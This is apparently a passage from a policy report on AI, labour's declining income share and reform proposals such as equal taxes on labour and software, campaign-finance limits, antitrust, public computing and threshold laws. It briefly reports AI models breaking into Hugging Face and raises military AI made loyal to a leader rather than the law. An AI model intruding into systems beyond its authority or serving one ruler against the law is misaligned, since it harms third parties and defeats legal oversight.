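A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies are careful not to offend them. The right to go to court does not depend on income either. Reformers have also won many corrections with little help from strikes. Standard Oil lost in court and to rival oil businesses, and opponents of data centers won at the ballot box.

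Votes and court rulings take effect only if somebody carries them out. A president who tried to stay in office after losing an election would need thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many might refuse. 80,000 Hours worries that governments could train military AI to be loyal to the head of state instead of the law, in which case the president would not need their cooperation. Pensioners keep political influence without working, but they live in countries that still need other people's labour, so their example does not show that a whole population could do the same. Whether elections and courts can still constrain a leader therefore depends largely on who can command the AI systems in the army and the civil service, which is a separate question from how many people have jobs.

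Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, which fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that large oil incomes do little harm where the winning coalition is large. If rich democracies automate first, Norway is a better guide to their future than Saudi Arabia. But Norway tests only part of the argument, because oil gave its government extra money without removing its need for people to staff the hospitals, serve in the army and pay income tax.

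Automation may also be slow or incomplete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047 and that every occupation would be automated by 2116. Since an occupation is a collection of tasks, the gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey also predates the advances of 2026, so both dates may be too late.

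Partial automation would not necessarily protect most people. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, then collapse before automation is complete. While wages are rising, workers who can do something AI cannot, such as repairing power lines, might have more leverage than any workers today. But if there were few of them, a government could buy their loyalty cheaply and neglect everyone else, as in the second column of the selectorate example.

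Another option is for every citizen to hold shares in AI companies. Dividends could then replace lost wages, and shareholders could vote on how the companies behaved. This would be better than depending entirely on state payments, because an owner has a legal right to the income. But that right depends on the government's willingness to enforce it, and millions of small shareholders would face Olson's free-rider problem whenever they wanted to overrule the managers. Wide ownership would be much easier to obtain while people still had other leverage.

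### The American labour market in 2026

American workers are receiving an unusually small share of what they produce. Pay and benefits fell to 52.8 percent of output in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that this is the lowest share since the series began in 1947, down from 63.9 percent in early 2000. Corporate profits rose 9 percent in the same quarter. By a different measure, from the Commerce Department, 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

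AI can explain only part of the decline in labour's share of US national income. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before the present AI boom. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, writes that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past half-decade. But his chart shows the share mostly between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least six of the eleven points lost since 2000 were lost long before that period. The decline also undermines one of Kulveit and colleagues' premises, that labour's share had stayed near 60 percent for over a century, though they used a different measure.

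The figures on jobs are harder to interpret. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and that revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months. But unemployment fell to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that it fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. Hourly wages rose 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent, so average hourly pay bought about 0.7 percent less than a year earlier.

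If AI had already replaced workers on a large scale, employers would have little need to compete for the ones who remain. But the economist Carl Weinberg, whom Rainey quotes, called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job has one and firms can't find enough workers. Falling real wages are hard to reconcile with such a shortage. Some people may also have given up looking for work, and the low unemployment rate would not count them. Meanwhile, investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November.

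None of this yet shows that workers have lost the leverage the argument is about. A smaller share of income means they get less from their employers, but the employers still need them. Better evidence would be a large strike that failed because AI systems did the strikers' work, or a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies. 80,000 Hours imagines the second happening by 2032. For now, personal income and payroll taxes supply most federal revenue, and a general strike would still bring the country to a halt.

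## Proposals for breaking the loop, and who would have to enact them

Workers can still strike and voters can still throw out a government, so reformers have some leverage, but they disagree about what to use it for. Most of their proposals would do some good if enacted, but it is harder to say who would enact them.

| Proposal | Link it would cut | Who must act | Motive now | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
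| Research money for AI that helps workers | Profit steers AI towards automation | Congress | Fair, since grants make few enemies | Public contests helped start self-driving cars, which replace drivers |
| Equal taxes on labour and software | The same | Congress | Mixed | Congress moved the other way in 2025 |
| Support for unions | Workers lack organised power | Congress | Stronger among Democrats | Bills passed the House in 2020 and 2021 and died in the Senate |
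| Limits on political spending | Money buys influence | Congress and the states, or the Supreme Court | Weak in Congress, strong among voters | Montana's 1912 ban lasted a century, until the Court ended it |
| Antitrust | Market power becomes political power | Prosecutors and judges | Varies with the administration | Google lost but kept its browser; Meta won |
| Public computing | A few firms decide who can build AI | Congress or states | Good, because suppliers gain too | Small programmes that lean on company donations |
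| Collective bargaining over data | AI firms use other people's work cheaply | Writers, publishers and researchers, with help from regulators | Strong among producers | Hollywood writers won limits on AI; Meta dropped news in Canada |
| A coalition around living costs and jobs | The public is hard to organise | Campaigners and local voters | Strong | 40 of 41 votes against data centers |
| Licensed private oversight | Industry captures a single regulator | Legislatures, then developers who opt in | Good, because developers gain legal protection | Credit rating agencies before 2008 |
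| Public ownership of AI shares | A few owners collect the gains | Congress or states | Weak so far | Alaska pays residents an oil dividend, but has cut it |

### Changing which AI is profitable

In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Acemoglu (2023) suggested six policies for redirecting AI. The government would fund research into tools that help people do their jobs, tax labour and software equally, give people property rights over their data, tax digital advertising, limit surveillance at work and online, and use antitrust law and other rules to weaken the dominant firms.

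The tax proposal has the clearest mechanism. Acemoglu estimates that firms and workers together pay 25 to 30 percent in tax on labour, while firms and investors pay about 5 percent on equipment and computers. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year before tax, and software that does the same job costs $70,000:

With taxes of 25 and 5 percent: worker $75,000, software $73,500

With an equal tax of 15 percent: worker $69,000, software $80,500

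At present the firm buys the software even though it is the more expensive way to do the work. Equal taxes would reverse that decision. But if the software cost only $20,000, the firm would buy it under either tax system. The reform corrects decisions only when the two costs are close, and that will happen less often as AI gets cheaper.

Congress could equalise the tax rates on labour and capital by cutting payroll taxes, which employers would welcome. But those taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, so Congress would have to find the money elsewhere. Acemoglu's other options, fewer deductions for capital and higher corporate taxes, would hurt investors. The budget law of July 2025 made the imbalance worse by letting companies permanently deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it.

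Research funding is easier to pass because nobody has to lose. Acemoglu suggests a federal agency for computing modelled on the National Institutes of Health. It might, for example, fund a system that helps electricians diagnose rare faults. He cites DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose contests helped start the development of self-driving cars. The example is awkward because self-driving cars replace drivers, and it shows that public money can start a technology without determining how companies later use it.

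Support for unions is not among the six policies, although Acemoglu gives legal trade unions part of the credit for better conditions in Britain after 1850. In their book, Acemoglu and Johnson come closer to addressing the circularity problem by putting policy last. A new public narrative about technology would first help build countervailing power, which would then press for specific laws. They expect the narrative to influence some managers, business schools and young engineers, but not the heads of technology companies. This order is sensible, but it leaves open who will spread the narrative and pay for it. Existing unions are one candidate. A bill to make organising easier passed the House in 2020 and 2021 but never got a vote in the Senate. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but such a bill would still have to get past a Senate filibuster and a Republican president.

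### Limits on political spending

Capping election spending by companies and rich people is the most direct remedy, but American constitutional law rules out most versions of it. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations have a First Amendment right to spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with a candidate. A second ruling that year gave rise to super PACs, as TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) explains.

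On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court removed another limit, striking down a cap on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The vote was 6–3, and the dissent warned of "untold harm", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). Winger's *U.S. Supreme Court Expands the Ability of Political Parties to Spend their Money* (2026) reports that limits on what an individual may give to a party survive because they were not part of the case.

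A constitutional amendment could overrule the Court. It would need 290 votes in the House, 67 in the Senate and the approval of 38 states, though not the president's signature. If Democrats hold the 258 House seats that NBC projects, they would need 32 Republican votes even if every Democrat voted for it.

All these legislators won their seats under the present rules. Suppose a congresswoman expects super PACs to spend $5 million for her and $3 million against her at the next election. A ban would cost her a $2 million advantage, whatever it did for the country. Her opponent would gain the same amount, but he has no vote in Congress. If he beats her, outside groups may well start helping him, since they want friends in office.

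The new Congress may be more willing than most, because some of its members, such as Sherrod Brown, won despite very heavy spending against them. At least 100 incoming members, a record, refuse money from corporate PACs, according to a count by the campaign group End Citizens United reported in TriplePundit. They give up little money by doing so, because a corporate PAC may give a candidate only $5,000 per election, while a super PAC may spend millions. One hundred members are also far fewer than the 357 whose votes a constitutional amendment needs in Congress.

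The Court could also reverse its own ruling. Two of the six justices in the June majority would have to leave or switch sides, and justices serve for life, so this could take decades. Justices don't need donors themselves, but they are nominated by presidents and confirmed by senators who do.

About half the states let citizens put laws on the ballot, which avoids legislators. On November 3, 2026, Montanans voted 65 percent to 34 for Initiative 194, which bars corporations, unions, trade associations and nonprofits from spending money on elections in Montana, with exceptions for news organisations and political action committees. Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026) notes that Donald Trump had won the state by nearly 20 points, so many Republicans must have supported the measure.

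The initiative's legal theory is based on the fact that corporations exist only because state law creates them. Montana would no longer grant these "artificial persons" the power to spend on elections (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*). An organisation that spent on elections anyway would lose its privileges in the state, including limited liability, which protects owners from a company's debts. Tom Moore, who devised the theory, argues that no court has required a state to grant this power. Bradley Smith, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, replies that a state cannot make companies give up constitutional rights in exchange for the benefits of incorporation, and that the Court will not play "a semantic game".

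Free Speech Center's *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge* (2026) reports that several groups sued to challenge the Montana Plan 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the vote. One of them was the state Republican Party, which is not a corporation but says the law injures it because corporations often spend money on its behalf, according to Winger (2026), in *Federal Lawsuit Filed to Overturn Montana Initiative*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a court stops it.

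Voters can use an initiative to bypass legislators who gain from political money, but courts can still strike down the resulting law. In 1912, Montanans angry at a copper company passed a ban on corporate election spending with 76 percent of the vote. It lasted until 2012, when the Supreme Court struck it down because it conflicted with *Citizens United*. Hawaii passed a law like Montana's in May 2026 and faces two federal lawsuits, one of them from the US Chamber of Commerce. Miller (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs* that the court heard the case over Maine's cap on donations to super PACs in July. Another federal court has permanently blocked parts of Maine's ban on political spending by companies under foreign governments' influence, according to Erikson (2026) in *Free Speech For People’s Statement*.

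Even if Montana wins, its law would do little about the main source of AI money. Of the $80.8 million in Leading the Future's filings, $75 million came from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave as individuals:

75 ÷ 80.8 ≈ 93 percent

If every state had copied Montana's law before 2026, that 93 percent would still have been legal. The law would have hurt the other side more, because Public First's nonprofit could not have funded the super PAC that backed Alex Bores. Moore admits that the initiative is "not going to stop Elon Musk from writing a big fat check". Its main effect would be to stop donors from using a nonprofit to hide their identities.

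### Antitrust

Antitrust enforcement needs no new law, and prosecutors, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring cases. Cowgill and colleagues found that firms lobby more after they merge, so an agency that blocks a merger may prevent some lobbying as well as higher prices.

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, described the government's cases against Google and Meta as major legal wins. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally monopolised internet search, and Google lost a separate case over its advertising technology in April 2025. The results since then have been less impressive. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and instead restricted its exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some data with competitors. He gave competition from AI chatbots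 as one reason for restraint. Two months later Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly, partly because TikTok now competes with it, and Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp.

These cases show that judges will rule against a very rich company, as they did against Standard Oil. But Mehta chose a remedy almost five years after the government sued Google in October 2020, and frontier AI changed greatly in that time.

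Antitrust is also a poor fit for the leading AI developers because they already compete hard with one another. Splitting one into three would add two competitors to the race that Anthropic blames for dropping its pause commitment. However, the developers may be less independent than they look. AI Now points out that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. Regulators could restrict such investments, or apply antitrust law to cloud computing and chips, where fewer firms dominate.

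Antitrust law can obstruct a correction. It treats many agreements between competitors as conspiracies, so five developers that agreed to slow down together might be breaking it. Ball notes that the same risk discourages developers from sharing safety information directly, so they use a go-between, the Frontier Model Forum. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but it would have to write the exemption narrowly enough that companies couldn't use it to fix prices.

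### Publicly owned computing

A government could buy its own AI chips and lend them to universities, small companies and public agencies. Researchers could then build tools that no large company finds profitable, such as Acemoglu's system for electricians. They could also study frontier AI without working for a developer, so officials would depend less on developers for advice about it.

Advocates of public computing don't have to defeat the industry to get it. Chip makers would sell more chips, cloud companies would run some of the machines, and developers could hire the graduates who trained on them. When the US government began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft pledged $20 million in computing credits. Better evidence comes from California, where the law that replaced Scott Wiener's vetoed SB 1047 dropped the bill's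 strictest rules but kept its plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

Easy passage is a reason for suspicion, though. Suppose a state spends $1 billion on a cluster, $600 million of it on AI accelerators, and buys them in proportion to the present market:

$600 million × 86 percent = $516 million to one chip company

If the chips last five years, the state must then spend another $600 million or let the cluster fall behind. It will probably buy from the same company again, because researchers will have written their software for that company's chips. Renting from a cloud company avoids the large purchase but leaves the state dependent on a provider that can raise its prices. Donated credits are cheaper still, but the donor can stop giving them.

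The dependence is also political, because a supplier with a large public customer has a new reason to lobby for a bigger programme, and officials who have staked their reputations on the cluster have a reason to keep the supplier happy. Lindblom thought governments depend on business for investment and jobs, and here they would also need it for the means of checking business. The state could reduce this dependence by using several suppliers, owning its machines outright and choosing software that runs on more than one kind of chip, though with some loss of speed.

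The national resource is also limited by its scale. A federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, while Anthropic raised about thirty times as much in one share sale. Public researchers with that budget could test models and adapt open ones, but they could not match the leading companies' models. A budget large enough to compete would probably meet much more resistance from those companies. It would also raise the worry from the Pentagon dispute about what a government might do with powerful models of its own. Universities or independent boards could control the computers, which would make it harder for one government department to take them over.

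### Organising before legislating

Some reformers in effect accept the circularity problem and want to build bargaining power outside government first. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should negotiate as groups over the use of their work in AI. They doubt that regulation alone can be enough, partly because of "the political capital wielded by AI labs".

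Vincent and colleagues argue that competition pushes the price of information towards the cost of making one more copy, which is close to zero. A writer therefore earns little from an article unless something limits copying. AI weakens those limits because it can extract what is useful from an article without reproducing it. The gains go to whoever has enough computing power and money to process everyone's information at once. In the extreme case, which they call a "capital singularity", very few owners, or even one, would hold most of the economic power.

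Bargaining as a group helps because one source is easy to replace and all of them together are not. Suppose 1,000 publishers have similar archives. An AI company that loses one archive loses $10,000 of value, but it would lose $1 billion without any of them:

Bargaining separately: at most 1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million in total

Bargaining together: up to $1 billion

Under the proposal, each group would hand its rights to a trusted intermediary, which could negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting. For instance, a union of illustrators could refuse to license its members' work to a company that sells automated illustration. That would influence the direction of AI more directly than most tax and spending reforms do.

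Publishers that agree on a price may be running an illegal cartel, so the proposal still needs government action. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to create a "safe harbor", a rule stating which joint ventures are lawful. They add that American states may be able to shelter such groups under a doctrine that exempts state policy from federal antitrust law. Either step is much smaller than creating a new AI regulator, and newspapers and film studios have money and influence they can use to push for it.

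Free-riding is a bigger problem. If 800 of the publishers hold out for a high price, the other 200 can make quick deals, and the AI company may find that 200 archives are nearly enough. Developers also already hold copies of much published work. Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023, after a strike of almost five months, but they had a long-established union and labour law on their side. A group has no leverage if the other side would rather leave than pay. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news the same year, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there.

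AI Now Institute researchers think warnings about biased software or human extinction are too remote from most people's lives to build a mass movement, and want campaigners to concentrate on household costs and jobs. Their targets include data centers that raise electricity bills, companies that use personal data to set different prices or wages for different people, and the cuts to federal agencies that Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency justified partly with AI. The strategy also relies on union organizing.

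This strategy addresses Olson's collective action problem, since people organise more readily against a harm they can see. It also produces unusual alliances. AI Now found both free-market and progressive groups criticising tax breaks for data centers, and local activists had already won pauses in construction in Chile and the Netherlands. The ballot results of November 2026 suggest that the strategy works, at least for data centers.

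It would be harder to get such a coalition to push for a change in the direction of AI. A household that wants a lower electricity bill may be satisfied once the company agrees to build its own power station. Some members will also want different things from AI. A nurse who fears for her job and a small business that wants cheaper bookkeeping agree only about the bill. The coalition could therefore win many concessions without asking for the changes that Acemoglu and Johnson want.

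### Private regulators with a public licence

Ball proposes to counter regulatory capture by ending the government's monopoly on regulation. A legislature would authorize an agency to license several private bodies to oversee frontier developers. Each developer could choose whether to join one. Those that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return they could not be sued for harm their customers caused by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

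Ball has practical reasons for preferring private bodies to government agencies, as well as the fear of capture. Agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and Congress often fails to fund the work it assigns. The office that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties but relies on outdated computers. Ball expects charities to fund private bodies more generously.

Developers have a clear motive to accept this, which makes it the proposal closest to the advice that Posner and Vermeule find most coherent. But it may not restrain them. Suppose a developer expects to lose $50 million a year in lawsuits over misuse. A strict overseer would cost it $30 million a year and a lax one $5 million. Joining either would save it money, but the lax one would save it more, so overseers that want customers have a reason to relax their rules. Something similar happened before the 2008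 financial crisis, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government could withdraw a body's licence. But that makes the licensing agency worth capturing. This may still be an improvement, since outsiders can probably judge a few overseers' records more easily than a technical rule. The legal protection is also limited, and would not have stopped California's suit against OpenAI, which is not about misuse by a customer. California's new scheme for certifying outside reviewers could test part of Ball's idea.

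### Giving the public a share

If AI's gains go mainly to shareholders, a government could make every citizen a shareholder through a public fund. The sums would be small at first. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 10 percent stake would be worth $150 billion, or about $440 for each of 340 million Americans. An annual payout of 4 percent would give each person about $18.

The fund would matter only if AI took over much of the economy. If AI companies one day earned $10 trillion a year, a tenth of that would be $1 trillion, or about $2,900 per person per year. A government that bought the shares today would have to pay a price that already reflects investors' hopes. Requiring companies to hand over the shares would be a large tax, and they would fight it.

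Alaska is the usual precedent. Its voters created a public fund for oil money in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline, and the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. It helped that voters acted before anyone was used to having the money. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the dividend during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

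A president can evidently acquire shares without persuading Congress to create a fund. In 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in the chip maker Intel, mostly by converting grants the company expected to receive. But public ownership can create a conflict of interest. A government that owns a tenth of an AI company loses money whenever regulation reduces that company's profits, and voters waiting for a dividend may dislike regulation too. Funding the dividend from all large companies, not just AI developers, would reduce that problem.

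### Acting before the stakes grow

If the companies' influence grows faster than the public's, delay favours the companies. Suppose reformers start with 100 units of influence and the companies with 60. The reformers' influence grows by 10 percent a year and the companies' by 25:

After four years: 100 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 146 for the reformers, 60 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 146 for the companies

After that the reformers are behind. If the growth rates were reversed, they would do better to wait. Nobody knows the real rates, and the public's rising dislike of AI in 2026 is a reason to doubt that delay helps only the companies.

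There is also a technical argument for acting early. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI rules which found that most of them concern systems already in use. The paper argues that by the time a system is in use, choices made during its design have spread and are hard to undo. It proposes dividing power over AI among citizens, companies and levels of government so that several bodies could object earlier.

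Early rules can easily target the wrong thing. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. Ball points to thresholds based on the computing used to train a model. Legislators chose them before developers learned to improve models greatly with extra training on reasoning, and he argues that many of the thresholds would have missed the first models trained this way. He would regulate companies instead of models, since companies change more slowly. A bad early rule also gains defenders, such as the consultants who help firms comply with it. Review dates and expiry clauses would help, but they would also give the industry a regular chance to weaken a rule that works.

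### Laws that wait for a threshold

A legislature can pass a law now that takes effect only if AI reaches a stated level of revenue, capability or effect on jobs. Opposition should be weaker at first because companies do not know whether they will ever be affected. Suppose a duty would cost a developer $5 billion a year once its revenue passed a certain point, and it sees a 10 percent chance of getting there:

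Expected cost before the threshold: 0.1 × $5 billion = $500 million a year

Cost after it: $5 billion a year

The developer has ten times as much reason to fight the same law later. Once the law has passed, the many obstacles to legislation in Congress protect the law rather than the companies. A company that says AI will not cause mass unemployment also cannot easily object to a tax that applies only if it does.

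Such commitments are hard to keep when the threshold is near. Anthropic's original safety policy was one, and the company dropped it before it had to pause. Colorado repealed its AI act before the start date, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties six days before theirs. Congress passed a tax on expensive employer health plans in 2010 to start in 2018, postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019. A delayed start gives a law's opponents time to organise, and as the date approaches they know exactly what they stand to lose.

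Some automatic laws last, such as the federal programme that since 1970 has given unemployed Americans extra weeks of benefits when their state's jobless rate passes a set level. The people who receive those benefits would notice if Congress abolished them, whereas almost nobody would have noticed the loss of the health plan tax except the people spared from paying it. A threshold law for AI would probably last longer if it also promised people money, such as a payment to every household from a tax on AI companies.

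The measure must also be hard to dispute. If Congress had written such a tax to start when workers' share of income fell below 50 percent, the Commerce Department's figure for the third quarter of 2026 would have triggered it, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for the second quarter would not have. Capability thresholds are even easier to dispute, since Anthropic found that it could not tell from its own tests whether a model had crossed one.

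### Using scandals and accidents

A scandal can give officials a motive to act that they lacked before. Reformers who have a bill ready benefit most, because frightened legislators have little time to write one. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Governor Newsom had provisions to revive from SB 1047, which had failed almost two years earlier.

But emergencies also move power to executives, who can act in days. Within seven weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance. After an AI disaster, a president might ask for authority over every frontier developer, and a frightened Congress might grant it without the narrow definitions and hearings that protected Anthropic in one of its two cases.

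Large companies can also gain from a crisis. During the 2008 financial crisis, the U.S. government helped JPMorgan Chase buy two failing competitors because it needed a strong bank to take them over. Officials facing an AI emergency would need engineers who understand the models, and most of them work for the developers. Strict security rules passed afterward could cost a large developer 1 percent of its revenue and put a small one out of business.

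A crisis can determine which reforms pass, as American drug law shows. Senator Estes Kefauver spent several years investigating the drug industry, mainly over monopoly and high prices, and his bill would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors. The bill was stalled until 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative their regulator had refused to approve, had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress then quickly required drug makers to prove that their products work. Critics have complained ever since, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount, that the stricter reviews delay useful medicines.

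Kefauver's patent licensing proposal did not become law. Thalidomide had made people afraid of unsafe drugs, but it gave legislators no new reason to break up monopolies. An AI accident would probably increase support for safety rules in the same way and do much less to help those who want to reduce AI companies' power.
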